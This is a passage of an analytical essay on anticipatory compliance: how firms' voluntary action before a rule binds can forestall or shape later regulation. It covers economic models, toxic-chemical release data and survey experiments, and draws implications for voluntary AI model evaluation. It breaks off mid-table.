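# Complying before the rule: how early movers have shaped later regulation, and what that predicts for AI evaluation

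## What it means to comply before a rule binds

Anticipatory compliance means doing what an expected rule would require before the rule is legally binding. A manufacturer may redesign a product while a safety agency is still drafting a standard for it, or a group of banks may adopt a code of conduct while legislators are still holding hearings. Sometimes the government then makes no rule, and sometimes it adopts one much like what the firms were already doing.

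Firms have often been open about the motive. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of the home-appliance makers' trade association, who said the only way to avoid government regulation was to "move faster than the government". They also quote a March 1995 Wall Street Journal report that six of the biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on sales of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), hoping to head off legal restrictions.

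An early adopter is a firm or trade body that takes up a practice before a rule requires it. A voluntary programme is a code or pledge that firms join without being legally required to, and outsiders may or may not check whether members keep to it.

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and what harm it could cause. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* places it among the main emerging practices for managing AI risk. Some developers began evaluating their models before any law required it, which raises the question of whether their methods will become part of binding law and remain there.

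### What it is not

In anticipatory compliance, a firm acts on a guess about what a future rule will require or whether there will be one. A company that refits its plant to meet a law that has passed but takes effect in two years is only preparing, because it knows the duty and can no longer persuade anyone to drop it. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where Congress often passes a statute that leaves the details to an agency. A firm that acts after the statute passes but before the agency issues its rule still has to guess at those details.

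Firms that comply early can easily guess wrong about which proposals will become rules. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) traced nearly 43,000 rule proposals that US federal agencies had under development from 1995 onwards. Agencies dropped one in three, after 41 months on average, while the proposals that became rules took 21 months. Firms reacted well before the outcome was known. Those with more exposure to pending proposals had higher overheads, lower profits and less investment, whether or not the proposals ever became rules. Only part of this reaction is anticipatory compliance, because a manager who delays building a factory until the agency decides is not yet doing what the rule would require.

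Firms also exceed the law because buyers will pay for it, whether or not a regulator is involved. Anticipatory compliance differs in its audience, which is policymakers rather than buyers. Tierney (2021), in *Contract Design in the Shadow of Regulation*, takes the example of bank overdrafts. If a customer with $100 in an account makes payments of $10, $20 and $90 on the same day, and the bank posts the smallest first, only the $90 payment overdraws the account and the customer pays one fee. If the bank posts the largest first, both small payments overdraw the account and the customer pays two. Some banks gave up the more profitable order, although it was legal and customers ignore such terms when they open an account. Tierney argues that the banks had policymakers in mind. While the federal consumer finance bureau's overdraft rule was under debate, a lobbyist could cite the gentler practice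 as a sign that existing law served customers well enough. A firm may have both motives, but a practice that customers never notice is better evidence of anticipatory compliance than one the firm advertises.

Lobbying alone doesn't change a firm's own conduct. Acs and Coglianese (2022), in *Influence by Intimidation*, describe it as a way for a business to show a regulator how hard it could fight later, which the business can do without changing its products. A firm may well lobby and change its conduct at the same time. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (2023) that banks affected by Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, lobbied against the proposals and also changed their financial reporting and business models before the rule was in place. Those changes are a doubtful case of early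 compliance because they reduced the banks' exposure to the rule, and a bank that sheds the business a rule would burden is avoiding the rule as much as complying with it.

### Heading a rule off, or setting its terms

Forestalling is voluntary action that makes a rule less likely, later or unnecessary. Economists usually call it "preemption", but US lawyers use that word for federal law overriding state law. Lyon and Maxwell use a formal model to analyse when forestalling can succeed.

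US law lets a consumer-product industry forestall a federal rule by having its own standard ready in time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must end a rulemaking if it finds that a voluntary standard is likely to reduce the risk of injury adequately and that firms are likely to comply with it in substance, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also describes reliance on such standards as a legal requirement for the Commission.

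Shaping is acting early so that the eventual rule copies or favours one's own practice. The favour can come through lenient treatment as well as the rule's wording. *A Signaling Motive for Self-Regulation in the Shadow of Coercion* models firms that would find a rule expensive and restrain themselves early to show the regulator what kind of firm they are, and so win leniency later. The most eager volunteers may therefore be the firms with the highest compliance costs, and their performance may get worse once the rule arrives. If so, early adoption is poor evidence that a practice is cheap or that the adopter wants strict law. Other accounts of shaping involve burdens on competitors or regulatory capture, meaning regulation that favours the regulated industry over the public.

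A firm may aim both to prevent a rule and to shape it, because it has to choose its practice before it knows whether a rule is coming. The practice costs the same either way. If the rule is still avoidable, the firm can present the practice as proof that no law is needed, and if the rule is coming anyway, the firm can offer the practice as a model for it. The two aims differ in what the firm wants from its competitors. A firm trying to prevent a rule wants its rivals to adopt the practice voluntarily, since a few holdouts could provoke one. Once a rule looks certain, the firm has reason to want the law to bind those rivals to the practice it has already paid for. A firm may therefore oppose any rule one year and argue for its own version the next without any change in its interests.

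### How a US rule is made

A federal rule begins with a statute in which Congress gives an agency authority to regulate, and Congress can write an existing industry standard into the statute itself. The agency then drafts a proposal. Existing practice has its best chance of entering the rule at this stage, because officials need technical detail and because, as NIST's *NTTAA Reports* page explains, a 1995 law obliges them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies (private organisations in which interested parties agree on technical specifications) in preference to standards unique to government. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the next steps. The agency publishes the proposal and typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, when firms can openly propose their own practice. It then issues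 the final rule, with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and a response to the comments. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, at both the proposed and final stages. People harmed by the rule can usually challenge it in court, where judges may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers, and Congress can overturn it through a fast-track resolution. These last stages can remove an existing practice from a rule but seldom add one.

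Dudley observes in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021) that people who want to influence policy often concentrate on Congress, though specialist agencies work out most of the detail. The drafting stage is the hardest to see because few limits apply to private conversations between officials and interested parties until a proposal is published. After that, courts and departments restrict these conversations or require a summary in the public file. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2011) studied 19 rules at seven transport-related agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey of interested parties. She found that off-the-record contacts sometimes changed what the agencies proposed, even after she controlled for other forms of participation. She expects lobbyists to supply information that agencies lack, including industry standards. What gets into a proposal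 tends to stay, since courts dislike final rules that go beyond the scope of the published draft. Yackee's sample covers one sector and only rules that began with an advance notice, in which the agency asks the public questions before drafting, so it cannot show how often such contacts change proposals in rulemaking generally.

### Kinds of rule that an early practice can become

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

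A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires firms to plan, document and review their own safety measures but does not prescribe the result. For example, US regulations of 1996 require a meat or poultry plant to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, and set its own limit for each point. The plant must then monitor those limits and write down what it will do when one is breached. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records, but they do not approve the plan beforehand.

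A performance standard fixes a result to be reached. A rule that a car must stop within a set distance from a given speed is of this kind, and the manufacturer may fit any brake that does the job. (Rules that name the equipment or the steps to follow, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, belong to the acting stage.)

Codification means writing an existing industry practice into a binding rule of any type. For example, ASTM International, a private standards body, maintains a toy-safety standard, and 15 USC 2056b gives that standard the force of a federal safety rule. ASTM cannot change the rule alone, because the existing version stays in force if the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects to a proposed revision.

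The type of rule affects how much of an early practice survives codification. A rule that sets a stopping distance either matches the early adopter's figure or does not. A legislator writing a management-based rule may copy the headings of a company's safety plan but leave every firm free to write weaker commitments under them. This matters for AI because Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based rules suit AI best, and that uniform performance tests are difficult to apply to general-purpose models with so many possible uses.

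### A test of lasting influence

An early adopter has lasting influence when its practice is in the binding rule because of that adopter, and stays there after the first serious test of the rule. Four questions break this down:

1. Does the rule resemble the early practice?
2. Is there a record of the regulator taking it from there?
3. Did it survive the first disaster, revision or change of government?
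4. Would the rule probably have differed without it?

A resemblance between a firm's early practice and the later rule is the easiest evidence of the firm's influence to establish, but it is weak evidence on its own. A firm that complies early is guessing at the coming rule, so if it guesses well, its practice will resemble the rule even if the regulator influenced the firm and not the other way around. The firm and the regulator may also have copied the same outside source, such as an engineering handbook.

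Evidence of borrowing helps to sort these cases out. Good places to look for it are the agency's statement of basis and purpose, the public comments, and the agency's replies. Agencies also report each year when they use a government standard in place of a voluntary one. NIST, the federal standards institute, collects these reports in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) and earlier volumes, but a list of exceptions is of limited help in tracing a standard that an agency did adopt. Given what Yackee found about private contacts, an agency may have borrowed a standard even if the public record shows no sign of it. A clear citation does not always identify the adopter either. The toy statute names ASTM, but a consensus standard pools the views of many parties, so crediting any one manufacturer would require further evidence.

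We ask about survival because a rule often meets little resistance in its first few years. After a disaster, the public wants to know why the government thought the firms' own version was good enough. A scheduled revision gives officials a chance to replace what they borrowed when they had nothing better, and a new government may dislike the whole rule. A young rule may not have faced any of these tests yet, and that should not count as survival.

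No document can settle whether the rule would have differed if no firm had acted early. The best evidence is indirect: what the agency wanted before the firms acted, what its earlier drafts contained, or what another country did where no firm had acted early. The answer will be a matter of probability, and in some cases it will be that the firms merely did early what the agency would have required anyway.

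### The rules that nobody wrote

Case histories of early adopters suffer from a selection problem because shaping a rule leaves more evidence than forestalling one. Successful shaping leaves the rule itself, a public file and often a trade association that is proud of its role. If forestalling succeeds completely, there is no proposal or file, and a researcher may never learn that an official once considered a rule. Yackee notes that most studies of rulemaking begin with the published proposal, by which time many possible rules may already have been dropped.

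Some rules that were never made leave traces. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to publish a notice when it ends a rulemaking in favour of a voluntary standard, and Chang and colleagues could count dropped proposals because agencies list their plans twice a year. An idea that never reached such a list is harder to find, and the evidence for it has to be statistical. Acs and Coglianese collected proposals from 69 federal agencies for the years 2008 to 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* (2023) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in business lobbying (a typical step up from the average) was associated with 25 percent fewer proposals. It also reports that agencies were nearly certain to withdraw a published proposal if the businesses opposing it had spent heavily on lobbying beforehand. Firms probably lobby hardest where they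 see new rules coming, which would push the correlation the other way, so the finding deserves some weight. But it is a correlation, it measures lobbying and not early compliance, and it cannot identify any particular rule that was never proposed.

Histories of individual rules are therefore likely to overstate shaping relative to forestalling. They also overrepresent early practices that regulators visibly copied, because few people write about the ones regulators ignored. For both reasons, these histories cannot be used to calculate a success rate, but they can show how a practice got into a particular rule and why it was later removed.

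## Acting early to head off a rule: the economic model and its tests

Most of what we know about forestalling comes from theory and attempts to test it. Lyon and Maxwell worked out the basic theory with the economist Steven Hackett. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2000) describes a contest over pollution control in which the firms move first.

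### The three-stage game

In the first stage, identical firms choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. In the second stage, the consumers who buy the product and suffer the pollution see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise a campaign for stricter law. Organising is expensive, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them, work out which remedies would help and agree on what to ask for. If they organise, both sides spend money on lobbying, and what the law requires depends on how much each side spends. In the third stage, the firms compete to sell the product, each deciding how much to make given its rivals' output. Abatement (cutting pollution) raises production costs, which lowers profits and raises prices, so consumers weigh the higher price against the cleaner air.

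The firms can work out in advance how consumers will react. Consumers stay out of politics if

U(V) ≥ U(Z(V)) − m(V) − f

Here V is the abatement the firms volunteer, Z(V) is the total abatement after a campaign, and U is what a given level of abatement is worth to one consumer. The campaign would cost each consumer m(V) in lobbying and f in organising.

Each extra unit that the firms volunteer raises consumers' payoff from not campaigning by the full value of that unit. It raises their payoff from campaigning by less, because a campaign would have won much of that unit anyway. If the firms volunteer enough, consumers do better by not campaigning.

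A company normally deters competitors from entering its market by making entry less rewarding, for example by building spare capacity for a price war. In this game, volunteering makes a campaign more rewarding, since whatever the campaigners win adds to what the firms have already done. Volunteering deters them only because it increases the reward for staying out even more.

The firms then compare two plans. They can volunteer just enough abatement to keep consumers from campaigning, or volunteer nothing and fight the campaign. Volunteering too little to prevent the campaign is pointless, because it costs money and leaves the firms with more abatement to pay for at the end.

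### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, each unit of abatement is worth 1 to the public and costs the firms 1. A campaign costs the public F in organising and lobbying, and would win total abatement of 8 + 0.25V. Fighting the campaign costs the firms 1.

If the public stays out, it gets V, the amount firms volunteer. If it campaigns, it gets 8 + 0.25V − F, where F is the cost of campaigning. So it stays out if V is at least (8 − F)/0.75. Firms that volunteer nothing face a law requiring 8 and pay 1 for the fight, so they will volunteer up to 9 to avoid both.

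| Cost of a campaign (F) | Firms volunteer | Is there a law? | Public's net gain | Firms' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes, requiring 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 1.25 | 9 | No | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.67 | No | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

When F, the cost of a campaign, is below 1.25, the firms would have to volunteer more than 9 to prevent one. They would rather fight, and a law passes. When F is between 1.25 and 8, the firms volunteer enough to forestall the law, and the amount needed falls as F rises. At F = 3, they volunteer 6.67. When F is 8 or more, a campaign isn't worth its cost even if the firms have done nothing, so they volunteer nothing.

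The amount firms volunteer is therefore a poor guide to how strong the threat of regulation is. They volunteer nothing when the public is too weak to threaten a law, and also when it is so strong that they give up on avoiding one. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the second case does not always arise. If lobbying alone costs consumers enough, firms can forestall a law even when organising is free.

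### Who gains, and on what conditions

Maxwell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, forestalling leaves both sides better off than if the firms had volunteered nothing and the public had campaigned. In the example at F = 3, the public gets 6.67 instead of 8 − 3 = 5, and the firms pay 6.67 instead of 9. The combined gain of 4 equals what the two sides would have spent on politics.

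Voluntary action may move abatement closer to the best level for society or further from it. In the example, firms abate less than the law would have required. But the law itself would be too weak in the model, because each consumer is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. This problem is worse for a large group of consumers than for a small group of firms.

The most important condition is that firms cannot withdraw what they have volunteered. If they could remove the equipment once the public had decided not to campaign, the public would expect them to do so, and at F = 3 it would ignore the offer of 6.67 and campaign for its net gain of 5. Maxwell and colleagues say that abatement has no strategic effect unless it is binding. They suggest that firms can bind themselves by building the change into their production technology, by selling an environmental group the right to dictate their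 methods, or by tying their image to the change through advertising. Advertising looks like the weakest of these, since a firm can change its advertisements. A testing procedure or a published policy is also much easier to abandon than a redesigned plant. In practice the public has some protection because it can campaign again if firms go back on their word, but it must then bear the cost of organising a second time.

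Another condition is that early action must not weaken the public's position if it campaigns. In the example, each unit volunteered adds 0.25 to what a campaign would win. If early action instead made the firms so credible with officials that each unit reduced those winnings by 0.25, then at F = 3 the public would stay out in return for only 4 units, because a campaign would leave it with 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. It would have gained 5 by campaigning against firms that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues rule this out by assuming that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. They admit that theory gives no reason to expect the effect to go one way rather than the other.

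The model also implies that the public can end up worse off when governments pay for consumer advocates. Such help can be valuable where the public is too weak to threaten a law, because it may push firms into acting. But if F falls from 1.25 to 1.2 in the example, the firms stop volunteering 9 units and fight instead, and the public's net gain falls from 9 to 6.8. The size of this drop depends on made-up numbers, so I would not put much weight on it, but the risk exists wherever cheaper campaigning convinces firms that a law is unavoidable.

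The game is played only once, so it doesn't model delay. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model firms, activists and a regulator acting over time. When their model includes a regulator, the firm also regulates itself to head off public rules. In the journal version, they find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, so the public may wait longer for protection.

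### The case for letting competitors coordinate

The model has so far treated the firms as a single actor. Acting separately, each would prefer the others to volunteer. Suppose the industry in the example consists of two equal firms, F is 3, and a law would add the same amount of abatement to each firm. To prevent a public campaign, each firm must volunteer 3.33. If one does so and the other does nothing, the public campaigns and wins a law that raises total abatement to 8.83. The law adds 5.5 to the 3.33 already in place, or 2.75 for each firm. Including its half of the cost of the fight, the holdout pays 3.25, slightly less than the 3.33 it would have paid by volunteering. Both firms reason this way, so neither volunteers, a law passes, and each pays 4.5.

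With these numbers, two firms acting separately can forestall a law only when the campaign cost F is above about 3.1, while two firms acting together can do so once F reaches 1.25. Separate action works when a campaign is expensive because each firm then needs to volunteer so little that it would rather do its share than let the effort fail. Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that firms can forestall a law without an agreement, but over a narrower range of campaign costs than with one.

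They conclude that antitrust law should let competitors agree on pollution limits. As they understood US law, firms could not agree to restrict sales or raise prices, but could jointly decide how much to cut pollution. In their model, prosecuting such an agreement would reduce welfare because it would replace a voluntary deal that benefits both sides with an expensive political fight. They add that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had itself held conferences to encourage joint action on toxic chemicals.

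The argument assumes that firms cannot withdraw their abatement and that acting together does not make their lobbying more effective. If either assumption fails, the public may lose from an agreement. The model also assumes that firms which agree on abatement continue to compete over output. A regulator would have to check that they do, since a meeting about pollution gives competitors an opportunity to discuss prices.

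### Toxic chemicals, 1987 to 1992

To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues needed pollution that was not yet regulated and a threat of regulation that differed from place to place. For the pollution, they chose 17 toxic chemicals. A 1986 law required US manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, and the EPA published the first year's figures in June 1989. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

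The paper compared states over those six years. It measured pollution as the quantity released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of it. It used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a share of each state's population, as a proxy for the threat of regulation. A state with many members has people who care about pollution and an organisation already in place, which makes a campaign easier to run.

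Pollution may affect membership as well as the other way around, so a simple comparison could mislead. The study therefore first predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and then found that higher *predicted* membership went with lower releases. The typical state had a little over two members per thousand residents, and one more member per thousand went with a release rate about 5 percent below the average. States with more members also made larger cuts over the period.

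The result supports the theory, though not very strongly. Release rates also fell each year by about 9 percent of the average for reasons that membership did not explain, so most of the national decline must have other causes. One may be the publication of the figures, which made campaigning easier by telling people what local factories were releasing. The paper cites research showing that firms whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their releases more than their industry peers. But there are no figures from before 1987 to compare with, and cleaner technology could also explain part of the decline.

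The two-step method works only if education and voting affect releases only through conservation-group membership. That is hard to believe, because better-educated states may have newer factories, and their residents may press firms as customers or neighbours without any thought of legislation. The data therefore cannot be used to tell whether firms were responding to the threat of a law or to the risk of a bad reputation.

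In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It offered publicity and some technical help, with no penalty for refusing. From 1991 to 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42 percent, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that firms had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies took the request as a sign that regulation might follow, but the promised publicity may have been enough by itself.

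Montana was the only state where the release rate did not fall. The authors think campaigning there was still too expensive for firms to worry about it, and they cite the Anaconda Copper company's decades of power over the state's politics. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns a single state and they had no way to test it.

### Does voluntary action weaken demand for a law?

The chemicals data concern what firms do, but the theory also holds that everyone else loses interest in a law once firms have acted. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this on environmental activists, government officials and ordinary Americans.

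The researchers first asked people whether they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic containers for packaged food. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programme was either broad (every company in the industry took part) or narrow (half did), and either deep or shallow. For plastic containers, deep meant at least 70 percent recycled content and shallow meant 30 percent. The study covered six issues in all, including bluefin tuna fishing, car fuel efficiency and neonicotinoids (insecticides that can harm bees).

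The table gives the change in support on a 0-to-100 scale. Each person answered on three issues, and each range spans the averages for the first, second and third.

| Group | People | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half of firms, deep or shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | +1 to −1 |
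| Government officials | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | +1 to −2 |

A programme's breadth mattered far more than its depth. A shallow programme that covered the whole industry reduced support much more than a deep one that covered half of it. The pattern was similar among 1,708 members of the public, who did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes. Two follow-up experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, confirmed that the opening question had not distorted the results.

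A second survey, of 608 officials, varied the share of companies taking part. The proportion of officials who favoured regulation fell by 11 percentage points when every company joined, by 6 points at 95 percent participation, and by 3 at 75 percent. A few holdouts were enough to remove almost half of the effect, which fits the idea that a firm trying to prevent a rule needs its rivals to join in.

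In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations based on these findings. Supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases when firms did nothing, in 16 percent after a broad but shallow programme and in 4 percent after a broad and deep one. He concluded that an industry can get most of the political benefit from a weak programme if everyone joins, and argued that outside bodies should audit what companies do. Critics had the same worry about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme.

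These experiments probably overstate what real programmes achieve. Respondents were asked to suppose that the companies had acted, so they had no reason to doubt that the companies would keep their word. Most of the measures were also drastic, and it is easier to persuade someone to drop support for a ban than for a moderate rule. The officials were mainly local, and fewer than one in ten of those invited completed either survey.

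Kim, Macey and Underhill's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reported a more sceptical result, using real companies and real proposals. ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a common label for voluntary efforts of this kind. The two preregistered experiments had more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. In one, people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and then gave their views on a bottle-deposit law. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support. They improved Coca-Cola's reputation for honesty, but did not make people more likely to follow the company's advice for or against the law. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that early action strengthens a firm's lobbying, though officials may react differently from the public.

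In the other experiment, which concerned Walmart's efforts on neonicotinoids, support for regulation *rose* by about 3 points out of 100. Two reactions seem to have moved support in opposite directions. People who read about Walmart thought the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, and people who thought so tended to support one more.

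A programme covering one company is very narrow, so a small effect is roughly what Malhotra and colleagues' results predict. The disagreement is over programmes that cover a whole industry. Kim and colleagues repeated that part of the earlier study and found no effect in their full sample. When they counted only participants who had passed a check on the information they were given, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result.

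Other research has found that voluntary action can increase support for regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of politically divisive corporate changes, such as a switch to cage-free eggs. Announcing a change could raise support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe a moderate rise in support, mainly among conservatives, after individual firms made commitments.

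The type of law may explain part of the difference. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the company was already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond it. A company's practice may make a stricter law seem unnecessary but a law that copies the practice seem reasonable. The same early action would then help a firm forestall one rule and shape another. This is a guess, since nobody has varied both the strictness of the law and the breadth of the programme in a single experiment. The Walmart result also fits this explanation poorly, because the laws in that experiment included a full ban.

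I think the evidence that voluntary action changes public opinion is weak, and a firm acting alone should not expect much effect. The evidence on activists and officials is stronger, but it comes from one research team and nobody seems to have repeated it. Activists and officials matter most in the theory, because a campaign depends on people willing to organise one. Giving an opinion in a survey also takes little effort, whereas the theory is about whether people will put money or effort into political action. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, with an experiment that offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The offer did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for climate regulation, and a repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results.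 But the voluntary action there was the person's own investment, and people may respond differently to action by a company.

### What is known about AI

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether telling people that AI developers already test their models voluntarily changes their support for a law. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers related questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms set the rules, and whether the approach was national or international. People preferred government rules to self-regulation by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for safety over innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.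 For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference either way.

Direct questions produce much larger gaps. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent of the US voters polled preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Method probably explains part of the difference, since a direct question draws attention to one thing, while Lundgren and Tallberg's participants had to weigh three at once. Neither survey measured whether people change their minds when companies act first.

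Early action might reduce demand for a law by increasing trust in companies, but findings on trust conflict. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the industry more tended to support AI regulation less. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Both results are correlational, so even if they agreed, they would not show that a company could lower support for regulation by earning more trust.

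Many Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure. People who doubt a company's proposals may also doubt that it will keep to its voluntary measures. Under the theory, people with that second doubt have no reason to stop pushing for a rule.

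Reassurance can still reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's impact on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of regulation. But these messages described what the technology does, and a promise from its developers to behave well may be less convincing.

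## Acting early to set the terms of a rule: the main theories

When firms expect a rule whatever they do, they can't gain by trying to prevent it, so acting early benefits them only if it changes what the rule requires or whom it burdens. Economists have explained how costs and the order in which firms and regulators act can produce such changes. Sociologists have studied how judges come to accept employers' own procedures as compliance, and political scientists have studied who gets a say on the private committees that write technical standards.

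### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds 2 to the leading firm's costs and 6 to its rival's. The rival cuts its output, and the leader gains 3 from the sales its rival loses. The leader is better off by 3 − 2 = 1, so it has reason to back the rule.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) worked out when a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. The paper was about antitrust law, which had long been concerned with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising competitors' costs is an easier way to hurt them. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if no competitor leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs sells less straight away. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and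 cost the large firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. Backing the rule pays if, at the leader's current output, the price rises by more than the leader's average cost:

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost, and σ is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by ε percent and the small firms expand their output by η percent.

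In the example, ΔMC is 6 and ΔAC is 2. If the leader has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2, the left-hand side (the price rise) is 3, and the leader gains 1 on each unit. If buyers are more willing to go without the product, so that ε is 3, the price rises by only 1.5. The leader then loses 0.5 on each unit and has no reason to back the rule. The strategy therefore fails where customers can easily do without the product or switch to something the rule does not cover.

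Salop and Scheffman add that a rule may raise profits across an industry even if it burdens every firm equally, provided that newcomers cannot easily enter and buyers keep buying. Unanimous support from an industry's firms therefore doesn't prove that a rule costs them little.

This theory does not require a firm to comply early, since it could lobby for the rule first and redesign its product later. But early adoption can create the gap between 2 and 6, because the adopter has already paid for the redesign and learned from its mistakes, while its rivals still have to do both. A gap can also arise by accident. In the 1980s Chrysler favoured a higher US fuel-economy standard than General Motors and Ford did, because it had already dropped many of its large cars.

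The model also leaves out the harm a rule is meant to prevent. Salop and Scheffman conclude that a strategy which raises costs and prices without raising demand must reduce welfare, but they count only the effects on firms and their customers. A pollution rule could give the leader its gain of 1 and still be well worth having because it makes the air cleaner.

### Committing before the regulator does

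Early action can also make a rule weaker. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, considered a regulator that is about to set a minimum quality for a product. Two firms sell it, and one firm's version is better than the other's. The moves come in this order:

1. The high-quality firm commits to a level of quality that it cannot change later.
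2. The regulator sees this and sets the minimum.
3. The low-quality firm improves its product to meet the minimum, or leaves the market.
4. The firms compete on price.

By going first, the high-quality firm can lead the regulator to choose a weaker minimum than it would otherwise have set.

This can happen because firms selling products of similar quality compete hard on price, which hurts the weaker firm most. If the leader commits to slightly lower quality than it would otherwise have chosen, its product becomes more like its rival's, which reduces what the rival can earn. The rival can then afford less improvement, so a regulator that wants to keep both firms in the market has to set a lower standard. The leader also ends up facing a weaker competitor.

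A small example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the amount buyers will pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and developing a product of quality *s* costs *s*²/2. If the regulator goes first, its best choice is a minimum of 0.096, and the leader responds with a quality of 0.264. If the leader goes first, it commits to 0.244, and the regulator sets the minimum at 0.094. Going first raises the leader's profit by about 1 percent and reduces buyers' gains from the market by about 5 percent. With these numbers, the minimum hardly changes, and most of the loss to buyers comes from the leader's lower quality.

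Like forestalling, the tactic works only if the leading firm cannot reverse its choice. It also fails if the regulator can announce a minimum before that firm commits, and then keep to it.

### Innovating to move the standard

In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) reaches nearly the opposite result: a firm that acts early may want a stricter standard, and get one. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, and the firms then do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator revises the standard in light of the results, and finally the firms compete to sell the product. The result depends on the revision, because the regulator cannot bind itself to its first standard and the firms therefore know that their research will affect the final one.

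The two models differ over what buyers care about. In Puller's, buyers are indifferent to the improvement the rule requires, as most drivers are to the exact chemistry of their petrol, so a stricter rule only adds to a rival's costs. In the other model, buyers value the improvement, so a stricter minimum makes the rival's product more attractive, and a leader that already exceeds the minimum would rather keep it low. A firm's attitude to a forthcoming rule may therefore depend on whether its customers value the improvement.

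In Puller's model, a firm gains from research because it lowers the firm's own compliance costs and leads to a stricter standard that raises its rivals' costs. But the firm must pay for the research, and its rivals may copy what it learns. It must also meet the stricter standard itself, a cost Puller calls the ratchet effect. The firm does research up to the point where the cost of doing a little more equals the benefit.

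He could not solve the general model on paper, so he chose specific numbers and computed the results. The table compares a single firm with two equal competitors. Welfare includes the harm from pollution. The last column shows what share of the greatest possible improvement each arrangement achieves.

| Market | Does the regulator keep to its first standard? | Required cut in pollution per unit | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
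|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
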